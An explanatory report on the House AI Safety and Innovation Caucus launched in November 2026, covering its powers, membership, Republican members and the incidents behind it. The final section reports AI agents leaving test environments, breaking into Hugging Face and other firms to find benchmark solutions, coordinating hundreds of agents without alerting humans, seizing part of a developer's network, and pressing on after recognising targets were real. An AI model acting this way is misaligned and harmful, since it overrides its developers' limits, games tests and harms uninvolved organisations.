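# The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of November 2026

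## What was launched, and what a congressional caucus can do

The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is a bipartisan group of members of the United States House of Representatives who want Congress to legislate on the most serious risks from artificial intelligence. Three representatives announced it on 19 November 2026 and lead it as co-chairs: George Whitesides, a Democrat from California, Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, and Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia. Another 26 representatives joined as founding members, so the group began with 29 of the House's 435 seats. A caucus in this sense is a voluntary group of members with a shared interest, and it has no power to pass or amend bills. (House Democrats also call their official party organisation a caucus, which is a different thing.)

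The co-chairs gave their reasons in Representative George Whitesides' launch statement, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026). They named three dangers: catastrophic misuse of AI, threats to national security, and loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and nobody can readily stop or correct it. As evidence they pointed to incidents, one of them in July 2026, in which models from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. They then committed the caucus to five tasks:

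- Champion AI safety legislation, both by developing proposals and by endorsing bipartisan bills that already exist.
- Respond quickly to AI incidents (events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm) by bringing in developers, technical experts and government officials to brief members and their staff.
- Equip congressional offices with news of AI developments and contacts among outside experts.
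- Raise public awareness through statements, opinion articles and press events.
- Shape Congress's agenda on AI, in part by giving a way in to members who do not sit on the committees that handle AI bills.

These are intentions the caucus announced on its first day. Most need little more than staff time and contacts. Those meant to lead to a law are harder, because other people control the steps between a proposal and a vote.

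In a one-page summary released with the statement, the caucus wrote that AI tools "have drastically reduced the technical skills required for offensive cyber operations" and warned of acute risks to critical infrastructure, personal data and the financial sector. Smalley (2026) quotes the passage in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. She also reports that the caucus's launch material cited polling from the November midterm elections, in which more than half of voters considered AI a major issue and 43% said they trusted neither party to manage it. That distrust is presumably part of a bipartisan group's appeal.

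Whitesides told Politico that he wants the group to be "a conduit through which effective, responsible legislation can be refined" and then reach the floor of the House, where the full membership votes (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). A caucus can help refine a bill, but under House rules it cannot put one on the floor.

### Registration, officers and resources

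The House's formal term for a registered caucus is a congressional member organization, or CMO. Creating a caucus does not require a law or a change to House rules. To register, organisers send the Committee on House Administration a letter with the group's name, a statement of purpose, its officers and contact details for the staff who will work on its issues, according to the committee's *Congressional Member And Staff Organizations* page. If the committee approves, it adds the group to a public list. At least one officer must be a member of the House, as Eckman (2023) explains in *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research arm.

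Each caucus decides almost everything else for itself, including who may join and how to choose its leaders. In many caucuses, the founders become the chairs without an election. Bipartisan caucuses usually have co-chairs from both parties to show that they are bipartisan, and the AI safety caucus has done the same.

Registration brings modest privileges. Members can have their own office staff help with the caucus's legislative work, mention it in official communications and give it a section on their official websites. The group itself can ask for an internal mailbox and a page on the House intranet. Eckman gives a much longer list of things a caucus may not have:

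- It cannot employ anyone, and it has no legal identity apart from its members.
- It cannot have office space, a separate website or official stationery.
- It cannot use the frank, the privilege that lets members send official mail without paying postage.
- Members cannot use the allowance that funds their offices to support the caucus as an independent body.
- Neither the caucus nor its members may accept money, goods or services from private individuals or organisations to support it, though members may spend their own money.

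A few people in the co-chairs' offices will most likely do the AI safety caucus's work alongside their other duties. The caucus plans to call in AI companies. Under the ban on private support, a company can send its engineers to speak at a briefing but cannot pay the caucus's costs.

A stronger form of registration exists. Since 2015 the House has allowed some caucuses to become "eligible" congressional member organizations, which can pool money from members' office allowances in one account and use it to pay shared staff. Only 11 caucuses had this status in the 2021–2022 Congress. The new caucus is a long way from it. Under the rules that the House adopted in 2023, a group needed to have been on the register in the preceding Congress, with shared employees from at least 30 members' offices. The AI safety caucus has 29 members in total and a few weeks of the current Congress left. (In 2019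 and 2021 the House set the threshold at 15 offices, so the number does move.)

Caucuses used to be better equipped than the present limits allow. Moderate and liberal House Democrats founded the Democratic Study Group in 1959 to counter the southern conservatives who then chaired many committees. It hired its own researchers, who wrote briefing papers on bills due for a vote. In a 1977 survey that Eckman cites, 37% of House members and 66% of legislative assistants said they relied heavily on its material for information about those bills. Republicans subscribed too. Its readers included many members who did not serve on the committee in charge of a bill, the same audience the AI safety caucus says it wants to help.

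That model ended in January 1995, when the House abolished the category of caucus that could draw on official funds for staff and offices. Of the 28 groups affected, 23 carried on under the new restrictions, though some observers had expected caucuses to fade away. By Eckman's count, the number of registered caucuses grew from 105 in the 2001–2002 Congress to 408 in the 2021–2022 Congress. Including unregistered groups and those in the Senate, the 2021–2022 total was 820.

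Numbers like these are a reason not to read too much into the founding of another caucus. The Committee on House Administration's list of registered groups, *119th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2026), includes a Compost Caucus, a Bipartisan Ski and Snowboard Caucus and a caucus named for the 21st Amendment, which ended Prohibition. It lists Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and a founding member of the AI safety caucus, as an officer of at least four groups. Joining a caucus requires very little of a member, and members can join as many as they like. Critics cited by Eckman argue that there are now so many caucuses that each one means less.

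### Caucus and committee

The House does most of its detailed work on legislation in standing committees, which are permanent and have fixed subjects. When a member introduces a bill, the Speaker refers it to the committee that covers its subject, known as the committee of jurisdiction, or to several committees if the bill spans their subjects. The committee's chair, who is always from the majority party, largely decides whether a bill goes any further, and most do not.

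| | Standing committee | Caucus |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | Holds formal hearings and puts witnesses' testimony on the official record | Hosts briefings and meetings, which have no formal standing |
| Subpoenas | Can compel people to testify and hand over documents | Can only invite |
| Amending bills | Debates a bill line by line and votes on changes to recommend to the House | Can suggest wording to a bill's sponsor or to committee members |
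| Sending bills to the floor | Votes to report a bill to the full House | Can endorse a bill and press leaders to schedule it |
| Staff and money | Has its own staff and budget | Relies on staff in members' own offices |

Subpoena power is probably the most important difference for a group interested in AI incidents. If a developer's model broke into another company's network, the caucus could ask the developer to come and explain. The developer might well agree, since it benefits from good relations with lawmakers, but it would choose whom to send and what to disclose. A committee could demand the internal logs and, if the company refused, ask the House to hold it in contempt. A caucus can, however, set up an informal briefing without a committee chair's consent, and people sometimes speak more freely off the record.

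Reporting a bill does not guarantee a floor vote either, because the majority party's leaders control the schedule. The House can also take up a bill that no committee has reported. In both cases, a vote depends on those leaders or on a majority of the House. The caucus's 29 members do not control the schedule and are too few to form a majority.

Members keep their other roles when they join a caucus, however. Zoe Lofgren, a founding member, is the senior Democrat on the House Science, Space and Technology Committee, as Nextgov's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025) notes. She can question witnesses there and offer amendments, including text that caucus colleagues have already worked out. Any influence the caucus has on the wording of a law will probably come through members in her position. Some of the critics in Eckman's report object to this overlap, since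 a member who promotes a cause in a caucus and then rules on it in committee can look like "an advocate and adjudicator" at once. They also complain that caucuses compete with committees and further fragment lawmaking. Eckman notes that organisers often consult party and committee leaders in advance to avoid the appearance of rivalry.

### What a caucus can do without formal powers

A caucus can gather information, coordinate its members, endorse bills and seek publicity, but it cannot hold hearings, issue subpoenas or vote on bills.

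Congress is short of information on AI, a technical subject that changes by the month, and most House offices cannot afford a specialist in it. A caucus that could reliably explain an AI incident within days would be useful to them. The Democratic Study Group won a wide readership with a similar service, but it had paid researchers, and the new caucus cannot hire any.

Coordination may be especially useful on AI. Bills about it can fall to the committees on science, commerce, the judiciary, the armed services or homeland security, depending on how they are written, and no single committee covers the whole field. Eckman's standard reasons for forming a caucus include allowing a comprehensive approach where committee jurisdiction is unclear or fragmented, and giving members a place to settle differences between committees or parties. In a caucus, a Republican and a Democrat from different committees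 can agree on a text before either has to defend it in public.

An endorsement is a public declaration that the group supports a bill, and it has no procedural effect. In the New Democrat Coalition's *New Dem Artificial Intelligence Working Group Endorses Legislation*, a working group of centrist House Democrats, with Beyer as one of its vice chairs, endorsed ten bipartisan AI bills at once. Other members can see from such an announcement which bills have organised support, and sponsors can cite it when they ask a committee chair for a hearing. An endorsement from both parties should carry more weight, because it suggests that a bill could survive a change of majority. It is also harder for members to give, and the AI safety caucus will have to find bills that both its Republicans and its Democrats can endorse.

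The co-chairs promised opinion articles and press events. Publicity can move an issue up the agenda, but it is the easiest thing for a caucus to produce and the hardest to link to any later result.

### Registration and the end of the 119th Congress

It is not clear whether the caucus has completed its registration. The Committee on House Administration's list dates from 2 February 2026, nine months before the launch, so the group's absence from it does not show that it is unregistered. Eckman writes that members must register a group if they want to mention their membership on their official websites. Whitesides published the launch statement on his, which is some indirect evidence that the founders have registered or intend to.

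Any registration made now will expire soon, because caucuses have to register again in each new two-year Congress. The 119th ends on 3 January 2027, a little over six weeks after the launch, with Thanksgiving and Christmas in between. Pending bills lapse at the same time, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. The caucus therefore has very little time to achieve anything in this Congress, and its founders must have had the next one in mind.

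Renewal is largely paperwork. The 119th Congress opened on 3 January 2025, and by 16 January the Committee on House Administration's *119th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2025) already included groups such as the Air Force Caucus. Caucuses can also outlast their leaders. The Committee on House Administration's *Congressional Member Organizations*, a list from the 2019–2020 Congress, names different co-chairs for the House's older AI caucus than it has today. But renewal does require a member who wants to remain in charge and colleagues who still want to belong. The lists for the 120th Congress will show fairly early in 2027 whether the AI safety caucus has both, and whether a Republican is still among its officers.

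### The claim to be the first

The co-chairs call their group "the first congressional caucus focused specifically on addressing AI safety and security risks" and say it also aims to keep the United States ahead in AI. They do not claim it is the first AI caucus, and Beyer also co-chairs an older one.

The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus describes its purpose as informing policymakers about the technological, economic and social effects of AI and making sure that Americans benefit from rapid innovation. It brings together experts from universities, government and the private sector to discuss the technology. Wheatley reports that Whitesides said in his Politico interview that most other House groups concentrate on educating members or on writing legislation within their own parties. His own group is supposed to produce bipartisan bills.

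The contrast is a fair description of the older caucus's stated purpose, but leaders of that "educational" caucus have also written bipartisan legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, notes that Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and co-chair of the older caucus, introduced the CREATE AI Act with other caucus leaders. The bill, which is only partly about safety, would give AI researchers access to a shared national pool of computing power, data and tools.

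The claim covers congressional caucuses in both chambers, and the Senate is the harder comparison. The Senate AI Caucus, founded in 2019, says on its page *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* that 15 of its bills have become law. One set rules for the federal government's use of AI, with safety and trustworthiness as stated aims. But the caucus covers AI in general, including support for research and development, and does not specialise in risks from advanced systems.

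Other groups in the House have dealt with AI safety without being caucuses devoted to it. In February 2024 the House created a task force of 12 Democrats and 12 Republicans, with Obernolte as chair. According to Nextgov's *House forms new task force to tackle AI* (2024), its job was to write a report with guiding principles and bipartisan policy proposals. In December 2025 House Democrats set up a one-party commission on AI and the economy, whose remit, according to Nextgov, includes guardrails and AI's effects on safety.

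In the nearest precedent, two months before the new caucus launched, members of both parties pressed for AI safety measures through an existing caucus and its working group. The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group that works on many issues, has a working group on AI and other emerging technologies. On 24 September 2026, the caucus's co-chairs and that working group wrote to President Donald Trump as he met President Xi Jinping of China. They asked for closer coordination between the two countries on AI safety, including testing and incident reporting, and for clear consequences when someone uses AI to attack American critical infrastructure.

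So the claim is literally true, even given all of these groups, but members of the two parties had worked together on AI safety before. Many of the founders have been doing this work for some time. Three of the four co-chairs of the older AI caucus have joined the new one (Beyer, Obernolte and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat), as have four of the five leaders of the Democratic commission.

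## Who joined, and why the Republican members matter

News coverage of the launch put the caucus at 26 members, seven of them Republicans. Smalley gave those figures and called the number of Republicans notable. The figures are right for the founding members but leave out the three co-chairs. The launch statement from Rep. George Whitesides's office names the co-chairs and 26 other representatives, 29 people in all.

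| | Democrats | Republicans | Total | Republican share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding members | 19 | 7 | 26 | 27% |
| Co-chairs | 2 | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| Whole caucus | 21 | 8 | 29 | 28% |
| House seats won in the 2024 election | 215 | 220 | 435 | 51% |

By either count, Republicans make up a little over a quarter of the group, though they won just over half the seats in the House. Roughly one in ten House Democrats joined, compared with fewer than one in 25 House Republicans. The House's 2024 AI task force had 12 members from each party, but it was designed to be balanced. Members volunteer for a caucus, so its lopsided membership is probably a better guide to each party's interest.

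Democrats also have other places to work on AI. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat and founding member of the caucus, co-chairs his party's commission on AI. In March 2026, he described its job as putting together "the Democratic perspective on AI" and a legislative agenda, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*. The new caucus can give him Republicans to work with, which the commission cannot.

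### States, committees and the next Congress

| State | Democrats | Republicans | Some of their committee seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Jacobs, Khanna, Liccardo, Lieu, Lofgren, Matsui, Peters, Sherman, Whitesides | Obernolte | Energy and Commerce (Matsui, Obernolte, Peters); Science (Lofgren, Obernolte, Whitesides) |
| Utah | | Kennedy, Maloy, Moore | Appropriations (Maloy); Ways and Means (Moore) |
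| Virginia | Beyer, Subramanyam | Cline | Science (Beyer, Subramanyam); Appropriations (Cline) |
| New York | Clarke, Torres | | Energy and Commerce (Clarke); Financial Services (Torres) |
| North Carolina | Foushee | Harrigan | Science (Foushee); Armed Services (Harrigan) |
| Texas | Casar | Moran | Oversight (Casar); Ways and Means (Moran) |
| Arizona | Ansari | | Oversight |
| Connecticut | Himes | | Intelligence |
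| Illinois | Foster | | Financial Services |
| Maryland | McClain Delaney | | Science |
| Massachusetts | Trahan | | Energy and Commerce |
| Nebraska | | Flood | Financial Services |
| New Jersey | Gottheimer | | Intelligence |

The committee seats are from the 119th Congress, and the last column is a selection, since most members sit on more than one committee.

Ten of the 29 members (34%) are from California, which has 12% of House seats. That is not surprising, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco. It is odder that three of Utah's four representatives joined. All three are Republicans, and the caucus has only eight Republicans in total. Florida, Pennsylvania and Ohio, all much larger than Utah, have no members in the caucus.

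At least five members sit on Energy and Commerce, which handles much of the legislation on technology companies, and at least seven on Science, Space and Technology, which covers federal research and technical standards. Jim Himes of Connecticut and Gottheimer sit on the Intelligence Committee, where members can receive classified briefings. Jay Obernolte is the only one of the caucus's eight Republicans on Energy and Commerce, so he is the only Republican member who could offer an amendment in that committee.

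Control of the committees will change in January, when Democrats retake Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) expect many more hearings and subpoenas after that, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the AI news publication Transformer's weekly briefing. A committee's senior Democrat usually becomes its chair when the party wins the majority. That puts Zoe Lofgren in line to chair Science. Himes is the obvious candidate for Intelligence, though party leaders choose that chair. Doris Matsui, who leads the Democrats on Energy and Commerce's communications and technology subcommittee, could become its chair. The senior Democrat on the full committee, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, is not a founding member of the caucus.

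The caucus's Republicans will lose what control they have over committees in January. Obernolte will have to give up the chair of the Science committee's research and technology subcommittee. The Democrats will then have most of the caucus's influence over committees, and the Republicans will matter mainly for showing that a bill has support beyond the majority. That support still matters because a bill that passes the House must also get through the Senate and, unless Congress overrides a veto, past a Republican president.

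The co-chairs announced the caucus 16 days after the 3 November election, so they were recruiting members for the next Congress as well as this one. The launch statement does not distinguish returning members from departing ones. Anyone who leaves the House in January will also leave the caucus, and losing two or three Republicans would hurt it more than losing as many Democrats.

### What the eight Republicans have said and done

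The launch statement quotes only the co-chairs, so Moran is the only Republican who explained his position there. He said that Congress does not have to choose between innovation and safety, that AI "should not be a partisan issue", and that the caucus would be a place to find areas of agreement.

Moran's interest in the subject began before the summer's AI incidents became public. On 25 June 2026 he introduced a bill requiring AI developers to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to the Commerce Department. *Rep. Moran introduces AI bill*, a report by KTBB, a radio station in his East Texas district, quotes his reasons. He called AI "a powerful engine of innovation" that he wanted to see flourish, "but not without accountability and not without human oversight", and said the rule of law should apply to it. He also wanted the Commerce Department to consult developers about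 when reports would be necessary, to spare the industry needless work. These are conservative arguments for a fairly modest rule, and a Republican could make them without criticising the president.

In *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, Irwin (2026) calls Moran arguably the most proactive House Republican on AI safety and transparency. When she interviewed him in October, he was about to hire a fellow for the 120th Congress to work only on AI. She could find no other House member recruiting personal staff solely for AI. The new caucus cannot hire anyone, so one specialist in a co-chair's office could provide much of its expertise. However, Moran announced the job before the caucus existed and described it as help for his own office.

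The caucus promises members outside the committees of jurisdiction a way to work on AI policy, and he needs that more than most. He sits on Ethics, the select committee on competition with China, and Ways and Means, which writes tax law. The China committee has staff who specialise in technology but, as Irwin points out, it cannot amend a bill or send one to the floor.

Lobbyists told Irwin that Moran was subtly nudging Republicans towards a stronger position on AI safety. Moran rejected the description and said that lawmakers decide their policies for themselves. Trump has endorsed Moran, who has good reason not to look like the leader of a faction.

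In the first week of December, Transformer published an op-ed by Moran titled *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*. As Hashim and colleagues summarise it, he argued that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Two weeks earlier, for the caucus's bipartisan launch, he had said that AI should not be a partisan issue. The op-ed is compatible with that position, but it was written for fellow Republicans and offers a more practical reason to support safeguards, which could appeal to colleagues with no particular interest in AI.

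Obernolte has the longest record of the eight on AI policy, as chair of the 2024 task force and co-chair of the older AI caucus. In July 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill to set federal safety rules for the most powerful AI systems. On 16 September he and nine other representatives asked House leaders for an urgent response to the summer's incidents (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Their letter called the incidents "warning shots before true catastrophes occur", while the president, a fellow Republican of Obernolte's, was playing down the danger.

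Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte's name is not on the new version. She has said that the two are still talking. The reason may be ordinary, such as unfinished negotiation over the text, but for now Obernolte, the Republican with the most relevant committee seats, does not formally support either of the main House bills on frontier AI.

Celeste Maloy of Utah is working with Beyer and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, on the SAFE AI Act, and is its only Republican backer. The act is a discussion draft (text released for comment before formal introduction) that Hashim and colleagues rate as the strongest of the current proposals. It looks like a later form of a bill that Jacobs and Beyer had proposed by October, when Moran told Irwin he was "in the process of looking at" it. That bill included parts of two measures Moran already supported. Maloy's reasons are harder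 to establish than her position because neither the launch statement nor the early coverage quotes her.

That leaves Ben Cline of Virginia, Mike Flood of Nebraska, Pat Harrigan of North Carolina, and Mike Kennedy and Blake Moore of Utah. There is no public record of why any of them joined. Harrigan, a former Army Special Forces officer on the Armed Services Committee, may have joined because the caucus presents AI partly as a national security problem. Kennedy and Moore may have followed Maloy, since colleagues from a small state delegation tend to know what the others are working on. These are guesses, though, and one friendly request from a colleague can be enough to get a member to join a caucus. Moore is the most interesting of the five because he has been vice chair of the House Republican Conference, the party's organisation in the House, and so belongs to its leadership.

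### Polls and campaign money

The midterm polling in the caucus's launch material suggested that AI matters to voters and that many trust neither party with it. An organisation promoting its own cause picked those figures, so it helps to have others. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a September poll published by Politico in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 17% thought this almost certain, the same share as among Kamala Harris's voters.

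If the most worried voters are as common among Trump's supporters as among Harris's, a Republican who talks about AI risk is not obviously taking up a Democratic issue. Hashim and colleagues also cite a survey in which 60% of the electorate, and 65% of swing voters, believed that AI executives who warn of danger are telling the truth. They are open critics of Trump's policy and chose numbers that support their argument. Voters may also worry about AI without basing their vote on it.

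Campaigners spent money in 2026 both to attack Republicans over AI and to win their support. Five days before the election, Curi (2026), in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*, reported a $4 million ad buy that used anxiety about AI against Republicans in four swing House races, about $1 million per race and enough for an incumbent to notice. In July, Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, announced a $15 million project to build support among Republicans and conservatives, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

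The Democratic advertisements threatened Republicans in close districts, who could lose a general election. Moran's East Texas seat is safely Republican, so his main electoral risk is a primary, in which the president's endorsement matters a good deal. Members like him are affected more by whether conservatives come to regard AI safety as a respectable cause, which Public First Action is spending money to bring about.

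The technology industry was spending too. Janssen (2026), in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, describes heavy spending by rival tech super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. A member who backs AI regulation can therefore attract both well-funded supporters and opponents. Irwin expects AI money in the 2028 campaign to far exceed the midterm totals, so members of the next Congress will choose their positions with that in mind.

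It is unclear whether AI cost Republicans seats. Two days after the election, Spicer (2026) argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that the party had lost ground on AI safety. Sean Spicer was Trump's first White House press secretary, so the admission is more interesting than it would be from a Democrat. But it is still one commentator's explanation, and election losses usually prompt many. Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed guardrails and Democrats should not wait until 2028 to deliver them, a conclusion that suits her party.

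Trahan and Moran, who both belong to the caucus, published paired articles in a Transformer series, one for each party. Both want safeguards, and each wants their own party to get the credit. That rivalry could help, because neither party will want to look idle. It could also make members reluctant to give the other party a success shortly before a presidential election.

### How much of a break with the White House

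Smalley called the Republican numbers notable because the White House has steadfastly opposed regulating AI. A Republican who joins is probably showing some independence. *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Trump has largely dismissed concern about AI as fearmongering, and Irwin found most Republican politicians reluctant to discuss the risks of an industry so close to him. Joining a public list therefore carries some political risk for them, even if it is small.

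Other senior House Republicans have kept closer to the president. Brian Babin of Texas, who chairs the Science Committee, described AI as a race against China that depends on "smart policy, not government control" in an op-ed, *Trump sees the China threat* (Babin, 2026). Jodey Arrington, who also represents Texas and chairs the Budget Committee, said the country should err on the side of innovation and argued that it needs to beat China. A former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed disputed the argument about China, according to *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says* (Foxhall and Dey, 2026). Neither Babin nor Arrington is in the caucus.

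Joining the caucus does not commit a member to any vote or view. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat and founding member, has a bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development, which he discussed with NPR (Fadel, 2026, *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development*). Whitesides, by contrast, said at the launch that the choice between doing nothing and banning AI is a false one. Since the caucus includes both Casar and eight Republicans, membership reveals very little about which laws a member would support. Republicans can also describe membership as support for American technology, because the caucus has "innovation" in its name.

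A Republican can favour safety legislation and present it as loyalty to Trump. Spicer, for example, proposed solving his party's problem by writing Trump's own AI accord into law. The administration has also adopted some controls on advanced models, so a Republican who supports regulation has not necessarily broken with the White House.

Republicans disagreed over AI before the caucus formed. In 2025 the party's main budget bill included a moratorium on state AI laws. According to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was among the first lawmakers to attack the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders opposing it. In the same letter, the governors praised the rest of the bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance". They opposed one provision with some force while staying on good terms with the president, and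 Moran's careful public language follows much the same pattern.

Bills are better evidence of a member's position than caucus membership, because a sponsor has to defend a particular text. By that standard, three of the eight Republicans have taken a real position on AI safety: Moran with his reporting bill, Maloy with the SAFE AI Act draft, and Obernolte with the original FRONTIER Act. For the other five, the evidence so far is little more than their names in a press release. If some of them cosponsor Maloy's bill once she and her colleagues introduce it, the evidence of a Republican shift will be much stronger.

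The founding members also do not include Scott Franklin of Florida or Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, Republicans who both signed the September letter to House leaders. They would be natural recruits in January.

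## The AI incidents behind the caucus and its plan for rapid briefings

The caucus's launch statement cites incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies were measuring how well their AI models could hack, in test environments that should have had no open connection to the internet. In both cases the models reached real computer systems belonging to other organisations, which no human had told them to attack. The models were working as agents, so they could take long series of actions without a person approving each one. For the tests, the companies had left off some safeguards they use in their public products, because they wanted to know what the models could do without them.

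### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials that its services use. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not know whose AI was responsible.

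Five days later OpenAI said the AI was its own. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said its models had been trying to cheat on a very hard set of hacking problems by breaking into Hugging Face to look for the solutions. A week later OpenAI said the models had also got into four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

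The caucus's statement describes the intruder as "an experimental OpenAI agent", but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, shows that many agents were involved. Most were copies of an unreleased research model, and others ran on GPT‑5.6 Sol. In a letter to OpenAI that drew on the reports published that day, Representative Greg Casar, who later joined the caucus, wrote that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated with one another, some 700 had taken part in the attack, and none had alerted a human (Casar, 2026). A few agents refused to join in. Others later took control of part of OpenAI's own research network before a security alert on 19 July led staff to investigate. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data.

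The August account also dated the start of the events two months earlier. Agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and an OpenAI team noticed signs of this around then. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know what those signs meant, and the company resumed testing. OpenAI acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It also said that if monitoring it already used elsewhere had covered these tests, its security team would have been alerted more than a day before the breach. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

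### Anthropic's three incidents, and a fourth

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, halted its cybersecurity tests the same day and had found three cases by 24 July. On 27 July it tried to notify the three affected organisations but at first reached only two, neither of which had noticed anything. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs.

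Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the tests, they did have access. The three cases went differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
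- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to go further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped once it had concluded that the target was real.

At first Anthropic considered these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. It changed its mind in September, after further experiments, concluding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said. It also disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026, which the July search had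 missed.

The caucus's November statement still gives the number as three. The error is small, but the caucus was set up partly to keep Congress up to date on such incidents.

### The reaction in Congress

Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, its senior Democrat, made the first formal request for a briefing in a letter to OpenAI on 31 July. In the letter, which the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published, they raised the company's apparent failure to detect the activity as it happened. Neither is in the new caucus.

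Ten days later House Democrats wrote to both companies. Casar and Doris Matsui, another future founding member, led 29 lawmakers in the letter to OpenAI, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). They wanted the company to publish its logs and answer a list of questions by 24 August. The same day, Casar led 18 colleagues in asking Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, according to his office's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026).

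In September, the warnings started to come from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on the 8th. He said that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He meant AI that surpasses people and can improve itself. *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (OECD, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of alignment echoed his concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning such a system.

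Coxon's warning is a well-placed person's judgement about systems that do not exist yet, whereas the July incidents are documented events. But the warning seems to have had a quick effect on Congress. People close to the negotiations over a Senate safety bill said the resignation was a large part of the motivation, LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. OpenAI was also pressing for legislation by then, and on 9 September it contacted congressional offices to ask for basic safety rules.

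House leaders were not obviously receptive. On 15 September Johnson said of the AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The next day Lori Trahan and Don Beyer sent House leaders the letter that called the summer's incidents "warning shots". The signers asked for action on existing bills. They wrote that committees had approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills and that members had others ready for committees to consider, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

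Six of the ten signers later joined the caucus: Trahan, Beyer, Jay Obernolte, Ted Lieu, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee. Only one of the three co-chairs, Beyer, signed. The caucus cannot give the signers the floor time they asked for, but it is a standing group that can follow up after the next incident.

### The briefing procedure, applied to the July breach

The rapid-response plan takes up one sentence of Representative George Whitesides' launch statement. It amounts to four steps:

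1. A significant AI incident or development becomes known.
2. The caucus brings together AI developers, technical experts and government officials.
3. They brief members of Congress and their staff.
4. The group identifies possible policy responses.

The co-chairs did not set a deadline for any step, define "significant incident", or say who would decide to call a briefing. To see how the plan might work, suppose the caucus had existed in the summer of 2026.

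| Date in 2026 | What became public | What a briefing could have covered |
|---|---|---|
| Late May to 15 July | Nothing, although an OpenAI team had seen early signs | No briefing, since the caucus would not have known of an incident |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports a break-in by an unidentified AI system | The damage, and how Hugging Face responded |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | OpenAI's preliminary findings, with Hugging Face also present |
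| 28–30 July | OpenAI reports the use of accounts on other services; Anthropic discloses three incidents | Whether other developers had checked their own tests |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish reports | The scale of the attack and the warning signs since May |

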